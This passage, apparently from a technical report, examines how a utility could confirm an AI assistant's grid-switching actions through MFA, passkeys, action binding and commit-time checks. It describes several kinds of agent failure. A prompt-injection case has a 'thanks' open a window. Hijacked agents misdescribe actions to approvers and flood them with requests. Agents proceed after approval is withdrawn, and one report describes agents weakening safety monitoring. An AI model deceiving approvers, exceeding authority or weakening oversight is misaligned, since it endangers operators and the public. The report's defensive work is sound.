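The ratings combine impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars, and are not success rates. The impact score is the worst of four kinds of harm: to safety, privacy, money or daily life. The window received a critical rating because someone could photograph the user at home. Its safety score, based on the risk that a burglar might climb in, was one step lower. A utility can't apply these ratings to its own equipment, because switching off a breaker doesn't threaten anyone's privacy but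 could cut power to a hospital.

The estimates for a defended system are less certain than the table suggests. Likelihood is the average of six scores for factors such as the attacker's equipment and skill. With the defences in place, the average is 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as unlikely. If the researchers had scored one factor one point higher, the average would have been 1.33, and the risk of an opened window would have risen from medium back to high.

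Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare a response. In a statement that June, it described several new defences: explicit confirmation before risky operations such as controlling a device, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said it had tested these against the original attacks and many variations, and had released them to all users before the findings became public. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products.

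The new confirmations address the right weakness, provided that a user cannot give one as casually as a "thanks".

In the breaker 12 case the operator was talking to her colleague, but the Gemini user was talking to the assistant. A voice check would have confirmed the user's identity, a filter like the one from Attention Labs would have been right to let the word through, and the transcript would have been accurate. The user did say the word, but someone else had decided what it would mean. Of the six premises behind a spoken approval, the one that failed was that the user was answering a proposal and understood it, since there had been only a list of appointments and no proposal.

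"Thanks" is weak evidence of approval. People usually say it to close an exchange by acknowledging what the other party has already done. An operator might also say it to turn down an offer, as in "thanks, I'll do it myself", so software that accepts any friendly reply as consent will sometimes act on a refusal.

An AI agent can also read too much into an instruction when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

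### What a better model would fix

Developers can reasonably reply that weak models make these mistakes, and that a better one will understand what people mean about as well as a good colleague does. This is probably right for several of the failures. Recognisers already invent less text after retraining, and a voice detector removes most of the rest. A more capable language model should not treat "thanks" as a request to open a window, and should more often recognise an instruction in a calendar entry as something the user did not write. The Samsung result used a fairly small model as the judge, so it probably understates what the best current models could do.

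Planted instructions will be harder to eliminate than ordinary misunderstandings, because an attacker can keep trying new versions until one works. A model that resists 99 per cent of attempts is a greater improvement for a user who receives one hostile invitation than for a utility whose attacker is willing to send hundreds.

Recognising speech meant for someone else depends more on what the system can observe than on how well it reasons. If a remark to a colleague and an answer to the assistant sound the same, no model can tell them apart from the sound alone. Extra microphones, a camera or a connection to the telephone system would help. With the telephone connection, even a simple program could ignore a "yes" that the operator says during a call.

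Knowing what someone wants is also different from having her permission. Suppose a future assistant could predict from the readings on line 4 and the operator's past decisions that she would open breaker 12, and was nearly always right. An experienced colleague could often make the same prediction. He would still wait for her order, because the decision is hers and she might be expecting a call from a repair crew that he knows nothing about.

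## Confirming through a second factor and a separate channel

Before opening a breaker, a utility can require more evidence from the operator than a spoken "yes". It can ask for a second factor, such as a key she carries, or have her confirm through a channel other than the microphone. People often treat these as one safeguard because a code sent to a phone involves some of both.

### Factors and channels

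Multi-factor authentication requires at least two factors, while out-of-band confirmation requires the answer to arrive over a different channel from the request. An operator who speaks a PIN and then reads out a code from a key fob has used two factors, but both reached the system through one microphone. If the system sends a code to an unlocked phone on her desk, the channel is separate, but the only factor is possession of the phone, and anyone who picks it up can confirm. A phone that asks for her fingerprint before showing the code combines two factors with a separate channel.

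For an AI agent, the utility should consider both the number of factors and whether the agent, or an attacker controlling it, could produce the confirmation. An attacker might gain control by taking over the software or planting instructions in an alarm message. An agent that has misunderstood its task might also produce the confirmation without any attacker. If the agent reads the operator's messages to summarise them, a code sent to her inbox offers no protection against it, however many factors she used to open the inbox.

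The policy service that issues the agent's short-lived permission should also check the confirmation. If the agent itself compares the operator's code with the correct one, whoever controls the agent can skip the comparison. The confirmation should reach the policy service without passing through the language model.

Similarly, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow the separate channel to end on the same device as the main one only if the device does not leak information between the two without the person's participation. An assistant that can read the notifications on an operator's phone would break that condition.

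### Asking again by voice

The simplest safeguard is to ask "Are you sure?" and wait for another "yes", but this catches fewer mistakes than one might expect. Suppose a stray "yes" follows one in 100 of the assistant's questions. An operator on the phone is likely to say the word again within seconds. If she does so half the time, the double check fails once in 200 questions. It would fail only once in 10,000 if the two stray answers were independent. A second "yes" is also no better evidence of who is speaking.

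Restating the action works better. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect household devices to its voice assistant, gives the example of a user who tells an air conditioner to switch to heating. The device reports a target temperature of 28 degrees, and the assistant asks the user to confirm both the heating and the temperature. The user never mentioned a temperature and would not have learned of it from "Are you sure?"

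*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) proposes a fuller version for control rooms, called "two-stage commit". The system says how it has understood a spoken request and exactly what action it would take, highlights that action on the screen, and acts only after the user explicitly confirms. van Dam recommends this for commands that affect several pieces of equipment at once, but the design has not been tested as a safeguard.

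In the breaker 12 case, the operator might have noticed the highlighted breaker while she was on the phone. But if the system still accepted spoken confirmation, her "yes" to her colleague would have opened the breaker. A hijacked agent could also describe one action and carry out another.

A PIN solves the problem of the stray "yes", because people are unlikely to say one to a colleague by accident. Google lets device makers accept a spoken yes or no as confirmation for actions such as dimming a light, but does not recommend this for security devices. It requires a PIN before its assistant unlocks a lock, disarms an alarm, restarts a router, switches a camera on or off, or operates a door, garage, gate or window. Google does not date these rules, so it is unclear whether they applied in early 2025, when Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to open a window after a "thanks".

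Google suggests only a spoken yes or no for locking a door. Treating locking and unlocking differently suits a house, where locking up is nearly always the safe choice. With a breaker, either action can be dangerous, because opening it may cut off a hospital and closing it may energise a line that a crew is repairing. A utility would therefore need the stronger check for both.

A spoken PIN is weak because other people can hear it. For this reason, Husqvarna, which lets customers start its robot mowers by voice, advises them to choose a code they use nowhere else. In a control room, colleagues would hear the PIN, and a recorded telephone line might capture it.

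In Google's design, the assistant receives the spoken PIN and passes it to the device maker's service, which checks it. If a control-room agent worked the same way, the PIN would be in its transcript after the first use, and whoever controlled the agent could supply it from then on. A spoken PIN therefore adds a factor, but one that isn't independent of the agent.

### A button the agent cannot press

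The utility could instead put a confirmation button on the operator's console. Nobody can press it by saying something on the telephone, so a press shows that somebody in the room responded on purpose. NIST wants such evidence of intent to come from the authenticator itself, to make it harder for malware on a person's computer to use the authenticator without her knowledge.

An on-screen button may not pass the independence test. Some AI agents operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending mouse clicks, and if such an agent can reach the confirmation window, it can click "confirm" itself. A physical button wired to the policy service passes the test because software cannot press it.

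The physical button is independent of the agent, but it does not identify the person who pressed it. A trainee could press it as easily as the operator on shift, so the utility has to rely on the control room door to keep unauthorised people away. A utility needs confirmation that is independent of the agent and also proves who gave it.

### A code on another device

A code sent to a device that the operator has registered provides some of the protection of both a second factor and a separate channel. NIST accepts two arrangements, in which the service either sends a code to the device for the person to type into her session or shows the code in the session for her to enter on the device. Either way, she has to copy the code from one channel to the other, so she must be taking part in both. In a control room, the policy service could send the code to a handheld device, and the operator could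 type it on a keypad that the agent cannot read.

NIST sets these conditions for the codes:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least six random digits | A short or predictable code is easy to guess |
| Valid for no more than ten minutes | A thief has little time to use a stolen code |
| Accepted only once | Nobody can reuse a code after intercepting it |
| No email | An inbox may need only a password, and attackers can intercept or reroute messages |
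| Restricted use of the telephone network | Someone may have moved the number to another SIM card or phone |
| No approval by a bare tap | People approve requests to make them stop |

The restriction on the telephone network covers both text messages and voice calls. An organisation that uses either must assess and accept the risk, warn its users, offer them an alternative and have a plan in case NIST stops permitting the method.

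NIST no longer accepts a popular method in which a person compares a code on her phone with one on her computer and taps "approve". It found that this method made people more likely to approve without comparing the codes. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until somebody approved one, which is called an authentication fatigue attack. NIST also doesn't accept picking the right code from a short list, because a person can guess. An AI agent that keeps retrying a refused action could wear down a control room operator in the same way, even without an attacker, so NIST's recommended limit on repeated notifications would be useful there too.

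9to5Google's *Google Prompt 2FA requiring fingerprint, PIN authentication on Android* (2025) reports that Google began requiring a fingerprint, face or PIN after people tapped "Yes, it's me" on a login request. The added factor stops a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone from approving the login, and it may interrupt a careless tap. But a tired owner can still complete both steps for a login that someone else started.

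### The odds of guessing

A six-digit code has a million possible values. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the service must disable the device, so someone who uses every attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a code. NIST chose the limit as a compromise between this risk and the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out.

The service must keep counting failures when it issues a new code. If each new code reset the count, an attacker could keep guessing indefinitely. About 693,000 guesses, spread over some 7,000 codes, would give an even chance of success. A four-digit PIN like the one for Husqvarna's mowers is weaker because it has only 10,000 possible values. 100 different guesses would succeed at least one time in 100, and more often if the attacker began with popular numbers.

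A utility may choose a stricter limit. Allowing only five attempts at a six-digit code would reduce an attacker's chance of guessing it to one in 200,000. But a strict limit makes it easier for an attacker to lock the operator out by entering wrong codes on purpose, which may be all the attacker wants during a fault.

### What a passkey changes

Even a code that nobody can guess is vulnerable to phishing, in which an impostor tricks a person into handing over evidence of her identity. The operator can read the code, so she can type it in the wrong place. An impostor who obtains it while it is valid can relay it to the real service, which will accept it because nothing ties the digits to a particular session. A hijacked assistant that cannot produce the code itself may be able to get it from the operator by asking for it on some harmless pretext.

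A passkey replaces the code with a cryptographic signature. It can be stored on a phone or computer, or on a hardware key, a small device that the operator plugs in or holds against a reader. Confirmation with a hardware key could work as follows:

1. When the operator enrols, the device creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which the policy service stores.
2. When the service needs a confirmation, it sends a new random number called a challenge.
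3. The operator enters a PIN on the device or the computer and touches the device.
4. The device selects the private key that belongs to this service's network name and signs the challenge with it.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key. A signature copied from an earlier exchange fails because the challenge is different.

A fake service has a different name, so the device does not use the real service's key for it. The operator does not have to notice the deception, and she has no code to read out to a caller. NIST calls this method verifier name binding. NIST considers channel binding more secure because it ties the signature to one encrypted connection. Channel binding still works if an impostor has obtained a certificate in the real service's name. US government identity cards use it.

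Some passkeys synchronise through a cloud account so they work on all their owner's devices. NIST does not allow these at its highest level of assurance, where the private key must stay inside protected hardware. The stricter version makes sense for a control room, because an agent with access to the operator's computer might copy a key stored in ordinary files but could not copy one out of a hardware device. The required touch also stops the agent from using a key she has left plugged in.

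At that level, NIST requires a person to authenticate again after 12 hours at most, and recommends doing so after 15 minutes without activity. These limits apply to login sessions. An operator who touches her key at the start of a shift shows only that she wants to log in. If an agent proposes to open a breaker six hours later, she needs to touch the key again to approve it. Confirming 40 actions in a shift, at ten seconds each, would take her just under seven minutes.

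A hardware key with a PIN gives good evidence for two of the six premises behind a spoken approval, that an authorised person responded and that she was responding to the system. It gives much less evidence that she understood the proposal. If a hijacked agent asks the real service for permission to open breaker 12 while telling her that she is renewing her login, her signature will be genuine and the breaker will open. To prevent this, the utility has to tie the signature to one exact action and show her that action on a display the agent cannot alter.

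### Gloves, dead zones and locked doors

The usual second device in an office is a phone, but many plants cannot rely on one. LoginTC, an authentication vendor, lists missing mobile coverage, old hardware and safety rules that prohibit mobile devices among the obstacles at industrial sites. An industry expert interviewed for TechNadu's *Resilient Access* says that remote substations and offshore facilities cannot rely on cloud connections either, and that gloves make biometric prompts impractical. NIST's OT guide also lists safety glasses, industrial chemicals, and scanners that become less accurate over time as problems for biometrics.

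The expert recommends hardware keys or contactless smart cards that work offline. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, likewise argues that passkeys suit operational technology (OT). Both have a stake in the technology, but government agencies have reached a similar conclusion for remote access. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for external services, partly to prevent unauthorised control actions.

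Official advice is less strict about access from inside the plant. According to MITRE's *Multi-factor Authentication* (2019), real-time control and safety requirements may restrict the use of several factors on controllers, workstations and operators' screens. NIST suggests that a user name and password may be enough for local access if a locked door already controls who can enter. This advice may change because NIST began revising its OT guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

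The reasoning behind local access works for people because they have to come through the door to reach the console. An AI agent on the control network doesn't need to enter the room, so a locked control room provides no evidence that a person wanted the agent's action unless confirming it requires someone to do something physical in that room.

**A local hardware token.** A card reader or hardware key at the console can provide that evidence. The policy service and its list of public keys should run on the plant's own network, so confirmation still works when the outside connection fails. A contactless card works with gloves on, though the PIN may need a keypad with large buttons. Without a PIN, anyone who finds the card can use it. The owner is likely to notice and report a missing card, unlike a stolen password.

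Cards bring administrative work, and NIST advises owners to consider what happens if the cards depend on office IT services. A site that has lost its connection may not learn that a colleague has reported a card stolen. Owners also need a way to give temporary access to staff who lose or damage a card. If a supervisor grants it because he recognises the caller's voice, an impostor with a cloned voice can get access without a card.

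A key switch, which closes an electrical contact when someone turns a metal key, is simpler still. It needs no network or battery, and a worker can turn it with gloves on. The utility could wire it to the gateway so that the agent's commands get through only while someone holds the switch in position. Software cannot turn the key, but an ordinary key does not record who used it and is easy to lend. The switch also lets through every command the agent is permitted to send at that moment, not just the one the operator has in mind. A switch that springs back when released reduces this risk because nobody can leave it on by mistake.

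A control room may receive an urgent request from someone in the field who has neither a card reader nor a data connection. The operator can hang up and call the number on file for that person or substation, so an impostor with a cloned voice would also need control of that telephone line. The number must come from a list that the AI agent cannot edit, because a number given by the caller or the agent may reach the impostor again.

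A call back shows that somebody answered a particular line, which is useful evidence of where they are but weak evidence of who they are. NIST advises services to check for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card, before trusting a telephone number, and treats any change to a registered number as enrolling a new device. A fixed line inside a locked substation is harder to divert than a mobile number. The person who answers could also read out a code from a key fob, which needs no connection and generates a new code at least every two minutes. This adds evidence that they have the fob, although an impostor could still trick its owner into revealing a code. Calling back also takes time, and the telephone network may fail in the same blackout that prompted the request.

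The utility can avoid the most dangerous kind of lockout by requiring these confirmations only for the assistant's commands. If the card reader breaks or the operator loses her key, the assistant can't open breaker 12, but she can still open it herself from her console.

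## Tying the approval to the exact action

When the operator touches her hardware key, she approves a description she has read or heard, but the gateway carries out a command she has not seen. The command can differ from the description if a language model writes breaker 21 instead of 12 in its tool call, or if a hijacked agent disguises its request as a login renewal.

Action binding makes an approval valid only for one exactly specified action. It depends on a trusted display, which is a description of the pending action produced by software that the AI agent cannot alter. Without this display, the operator could sign the exact command and still believe it was something else. Each approval can be used only once and expires after a set time if unused. Binding supports the fifth of the six premises behind a spoken approval, that the system carries out what it proposed. The trusted display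 supports the third, that the operator understood the proposal.

### Select before operate

Grid protocols have long had a simple form of binding. In DNP3, a supervisory server can send a SELECT message, which arms a breaker without moving it. According to Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes*, the breaker operates only when a matching OPERATE message follows. A single corrupted message is therefore unlikely to move equipment. The server can also send a DIRECT OPERATE message, which skips the SELECT step.

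The selection expires if no OPERATE command follows. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), written for users of its supervisory software, explains that the field unit sets the time limit and can handle only one such sequence at a time.

IEC 61850, a family of standards for communication in substations, has a stricter version. A program that selects a breaker reserves it until the time limit runs out, and can send the intended value, such as "open", with the selection (WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*). The device can then reject the selection immediately if its interlocks, the built-in rules against unsafe switching, block opening. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) adds that the device can also reject a request whose timestamp is too old. An ABB relay manual hosted by ManualsLib lists select-before-operate with "enhanced security" as the normal setting for circuit breakers.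 In that mode, only the program that selected the breaker can operate it.

These checks link the two messages to each other, but not to a person's decision. If the language model writes 21 instead of the breaker the person approved, the server selects and then operates breaker 21, and the device detects no error. Basic DNP3 also has no authentication, so a matching pair of messages doesn't show who sent them.

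Some systems lack even these checks. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines the control boxes that limit the power of devices connected to German smart meters. Their specification calls for direct control without a selection step, and neither it nor IEC 61850 requires the box to check whether a command is out of date.

It is better to obtain the operator's approval before sending either message, then send both in quick succession. With AVEVA's software, pausing between the messages for her approval would let the readings go stale, because the software stops polling a field unit while a selection is pending. Under IEC 61850, the agent's selection would lock out every other program during the pause, possibly including her own console.

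### A payment code for one payment

European payment law ties an approval to what the payer has seen. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that applies strong authentication to a remote electronic payment must show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. This is known as dynamic linking. If a customer approves a payment of €80 to a plumber and malware then replaces the plumber's account with another, the code no longer works.

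The regulation also requires the bank to protect the information it shows the payer from alteration at every stage, and bars it from accepting any code more than once. If the same phone both shows the payment and produces the code, the safeguards must include separate secure environments within the phone.

Banks may choose their own technology. The European Banking Authority says on its Q&A site (EBA) that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. A utility can likewise let a central service compute the code, as long as the operator sees the right fields and her approval covers them.

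The EU is replacing the directive behind this regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the parliamentary vote and reports that most of the new provisions will apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

An amount and a payee cover most of what a payer cares about. A switching order needs more fields, because more than one substation can have a breaker 12, and each of those breakers can be opened or closed.

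### A signed record for breaker 12

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that binds approvals for office agents, which send emails and make payments. The same design would work for a breaker as follows:

1. The agent asks the policy service to open breaker 12. It may add an explanation, but the explanation does not become part of the action.
2. The service looks the breaker up in the utility's equipment register, writes the action as a record with fixed fields, and stores the record.
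3. It computes a digest of the record, a short value that serves as a fingerprint of the text.
4. A panel that the agent cannot write to shows the operator the fields of the stored record.
5. She reads them, enters her PIN and touches her key, which signs a challenge computed from the digest.
6. The service checks her signature and the time limit, and makes sure that nobody has used this request number before. It marks the number as used and sends the stored action to the gateway.

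The digest is h = SHA-256(record), and the challenge is c = SHA-256(h, request number, n), where n is a random number that the service has not used before. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. A signature on c therefore commits the operator to every field in the record.

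Suppose that something changes 12 to 21 after she has signed:

| Field | Record she signed | Command presented later |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Northfield substation | Northfield substation |
| Device | Breaker 12 | Breaker 21 |
| Operation | Open | Open |
| Valid until | 14:32:00 | 14:32:00 |
| Request number | 4417 | 4417 |
| Start of digest (invented) | 8e41 | 3b07 |

Her signature matches only the first digest, so the service refuses the command and neither breaker moves. The agent doesn't need to resend the command. It can cite request 4417, and the service will execute the command it stored.

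The outcome is different if the model writes 21 in its first request. The record, the digest and the panel will all refer to breaker 21, and the signature will be valid. The operator can catch the error only by reading the panel. A utility could require her to enter the breaker number on the panel before she signs, so that, as with a spoken order, she supplies the number herself instead of agreeing to one. She would type 12, the service would find 21 in the record, and the request would fail.

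Mylonas and colleagues' assistant for the Greek grid uses a related mechanism, a single-use approval token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact arguments.

The approval record needs one agreed way to write each value, because 4.7 and 4.70 are the same set point but produce different digests. Kodathala and colleagues found this kind of problem in an approval system from Microsoft, where three of five sample decimal numbers would have given a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch would block a valid command rather than admit a false one, but a blocked command can also do harm in a control room.

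The name on the panel must match the right equipment. A DNP3 message identifies a breaker only by an index number, as an example in *Man-in-The-Middle Attacks and Defense in a Power System Cyber-Physical Testbed* (2021) shows. If the register pairs "breaker 12" with the wrong index, the operator will sign a record that looks correct, and a different breaker will open. The record should therefore include both the name and the index, and the utility should control changes to the register as strictly as changes to a controller's program.

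The protection also ends at the gateway if the link from there to the controller uses basic DNP3, because the controller cannot check the operator's signature. Placing the gateway close to the controller leaves less of the network exposed.

Finally, the operator's key does not display what it signs. A passkey signs whatever challenge it receives, so she depends on the panel to show the record that belongs to that challenge. Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin proved the main binding properties, assuming that the person decides from the fields and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a key in her name, and that the page showing the action is honest. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

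### Tests on office agents

Kodathala and colleagues treat an approval as a second factor only if it meets two conditions. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that executes. A "yes" spoken to the agent fails the first condition. A one-time code on a separate device can meet the first but fails the second, because the code contains nothing about the action it authorises.

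They audited ten runtimes, the software packages developers use to build agents, to find out what a built-in request for approval guarantees. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth. They could measure whether approval was tied to the exact action in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied it fully, one did so in part, and four let the action change after the person had approved it. OpenAI's package was among the three, and rejected a resumed run whose details no longer matched. None of the seven runtimes they could test for flooding limited the number of approval requests within a run, and in five a single turn of the model produced 20 pending approvals. No runtime appeared to produce a signed receipt that an outsider could verify.

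The audit covers only default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. A utility should still ask its supplier exactly what pressing "approve" authorises, because the supplier's system could fall into any of these groups.

The experiments used a fully compromised agent and simulated approvers. Attacks made after approval, such as substituting another action or reusing an old approval, always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session and never succeeded when it was tied to the exact action. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows almost directly from the design.

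Lying about the action is harder to stop. The test used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted one from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work such as email and banking. In each, the agent described the action the user had asked for while requesting the planted one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted card plus agent's explanation | Trusted card only |
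|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the user's task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The main result is the fall from 54 to 3 per cent, and the remaining 3 per cent were all actions that the system allowed without asking for approval. But the approver in the first row compares every detail with the right answer and never gets tired, so its result is an upper limit on what a person could achieve. The trusted card doesn't help the approver in the second row until the agent's explanation is removed.

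An operator can ignore a box of text on a panel, but she will probably hear a voice assistant say "opening breaker 12, as discussed" while she looks at the fields. So the safest arrangement is for the assistant to stay silent while a request is on the panel.

Showing only some of the fields is also risky. In tests with a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20 per cent of attacks got through when the display showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6 per cent when it showed the full card.

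Some companies let a language model approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models refused an average of 30 per cent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 per cent when shown the trusted card. In one case the agent sent the requested email but added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

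The models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message texts. Of the 103 refusals, 88 were objections to the placeholder, and without those the rate would be about 2 per cent. A control room display could similarly lead operators to refuse harmless requests if it showed internal codes instead of the names they use.

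No human approvers took part in any of these tests, so the results provide little evidence of how often an operator would notice a wrong breaker number on a panel, particularly at the end of a night shift.

A second device brought no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a separate phone in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario, approver and design setting. The other three differed because only the phone version let people approve similar actions in advance, not because it used a second device. These results apply only to attacks like the simulated one, in which the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. For a utility, they suggest that a panel on the console may be good enough if the agent cannot reach the software behind it. If the agent runs on the same workstation, the tests don't show that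 a panel is enough, and a separate device remains the better choice.

Flooding the approver with repeated requests also remained a problem. Without limits on requests, an agent that kept asking always eventually got an approval from the approver that sometimes overlooks details. With one pending request at a time and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials. Binding limits such an approval to a single action, but that action may be enough for the attacker.

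### When conditions change after the approval

An operator's signature on a request can be genuine and unexpired but out of date, for example if a repair crew started work on the line a minute after she signed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the remedy commit-time authorisation, which requires the system that carries out an action to confirm, at the moment it does so, that a complete and current justification exists for that exact action.

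Such failures already occur in software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting a script after a user had approved running it.

The word "complete" prevents an error. Suppose the operator approves opening breaker 12 at 14:00, when no crew is on the line. At 14:05 a crew signs on. She approves the opening again, taking the crew into account, but then withdraws the second approval. Software might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current crew list. Both checks would pass, the first because of the 14:00 approval and the second because of the withdrawn 14:05 approval. No single approval meets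 both conditions, so the breaker must stay closed.

The check and the action also have to be one indivisible step, or a crew could sign on between them. This is straightforward when one system holds both the approvals and the crew list. When separate systems hold them, the approval system can issue a reservation for one exact action, which the gateway uses up as it acts. The reservation may still be valid after the approval is withdrawn. If it lasts τ seconds and each system's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the gateway can act on it no later than τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With τ = 30 and ε = 1, a crew could be exposed to an outdated approval for up to 32 seconds. A utility that finds this too long needs a way to cancel reservations at the gateway.

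An agent may not notice that conditions have changed since the approval was given. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models, which were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions partway through. Without any signal of this, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In many of these runs they had no way of finding out, but of the 14 withdrawals or changed conditions that their ordinary tools would have revealed, GPT-5.6 Sol missed eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed nine. With a plain notice, they went ahead in one run and none, respectively. Two smaller models still went ahead in 10 and 15 runs with a notice, in some cases because they had sent the command before it could arrive.

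Good models evidently comply with a withdrawal of approval when it is in their input, but they do not reliably check for one, so the gateway should do the checking. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. But the gateway can check only the facts it receives. If the crew tells the operator by phone that it is starting work and nobody enters this in the system, request 4417 will pass.

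### An excavator with a full bucket

Many physical actions take time, and permission can lapse partway through. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, studied this with a simulated 30-tonne excavator instructed by a language model. The operator specifies where it may dump soil. Separate software turns each proposed action into an exact path for the arm and bucket and issues a one-use permission, called a lease, that contains digests of the action, the path and the operator's current rules.

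Just before the machine moves, the gateway compares all of these with what it is about to execute and checks that the permission is still in force. A loaded arm sags slightly while it waits, so the lease allows each joint to drift by about 6 degrees. A version that required an exact match blocked every attack but also rejected 24 of 120 harmless requests, whereas the version with a tolerance accepted all 120. For breaker 12, a utility could likewise require the device and operation to match exactly but let the measured current vary within limits.

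In 552 attack cases, the full system allowed no unauthorised movement. A simpler gateway let 120 through. It checked everything at the time of approval, but before the movement it checked only that the permission was genuine, unexpired and unused. In one group of tests, the attacker presented a different dump path that the rules allowed but the operator had not approved this time. The full system refused the movement, while gateways that checked only whether it was feasible and allowed by the rules carried it out.

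Some threats could be stopped without tying the approval to the exact action. When Heydari Shahna and colleagues had two small language models plan from misleading documents, a simple check against the permitted sites stopped every bad command. The lease mattered when one permitted action replaced another, or when the permission changed after approval.

They then closed the dump site while the excavator was moving. A gateway that checked only at the start let the excavator finish and drop up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil, its whole load, in the closed site. With a check every 10 milliseconds and a planned stop, it dropped at most 0.33 cubic metres there, and nothing if the site closed before the bucket began to empty.

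Freezing the controls would have spilled less, at most 0.24 cubic metres. But the loaded arm would have swung back by up to 25 degrees and pushed its drive to the limit, while the planned stop kept the swing to 0.05 degrees. An abrupt halt can itself be hazardous, so each action needs a stopping procedure that suits it.

All these results come from simulation, where the machine stood still while the software calculated how to stop, typically for 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving during that time. On the grid, a breaker opens too quickly for anyone to stop it, so the last useful check for breaker 12 is the one just before the command. Slower actions allow later checks. In the stepwise reactor procedure that GPT-4o recommended, for example, a gateway could check the permission again at every hold.

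### A mistake shown truthfully

Like a readback, binding cannot catch an order that was wrong from the start. Suppose the fault is behind breaker 14, but the operator misreads her diagram and asks for breaker 12. The panel shows breaker 12, she signs, and the wrong customers lose power. Having her enter the number on the panel would not have helped, because she would have typed 12.

Checking a command's form does not help either. The language-model system for operating chemical plants described in *OperAItor* (2026) rejects commands with unknown targets or out-of-range set points, but the paper states that a command that passes may still fail to restore the process or may trigger a protective shutdown. Similarly, the system in Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) checks that each field of an action comes from a source entitled to set it, but the paper treats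 the quality of the decision as a separate problem.

Software can catch some of these mistakes by predicting their consequences. In *TwinGridShield* (2026), a simulation of the network calculates the state the grid would be in after each proposed action. If that state would break any of the limits in the system's rules, the system withholds the action, lists the limits it would break and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The check doesn't depend on how the request is worded, so it works equally well whether the request comes from a hijacked agent or an honest misunderstanding.

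The simulation would catch the operator's error if opening breaker 12 would overload a neighbouring line. If the grid can run safely without breaker 12, the simulation would not flag the command, even though the fault would remain and a district would lose power needlessly. The panel could also show her the predicted effect, such as "Breaker 12 disconnects 3,100 customers; the fault on breaker 14 remains." That would give her a second chance to notice the error, provided that the software has located the fault correctly.

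## Which actions need approval, from how many people, and what happens in an emergency

The operator can catch a wrong breaker number only if she reads the panel, and she will read it less carefully the more approval requests she gets. A utility therefore has to decide which of the assistant's actions justify interrupting her, which need more than one person's approval, and what happens when there is no time to ask.

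### How often people approve without checking

Checking requests carefully takes time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge requests from an AI agent. Those who saw all the evidence, arranged to show what the action would do, took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, approving 40 switching actions would take about 22 minutes of an operator's shift. If the assistant also asked about 360 small set point changes, she would spend more than three and a half hours on approvals in total.

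Few people would keep that up. Most would start approving without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability of AI agents.

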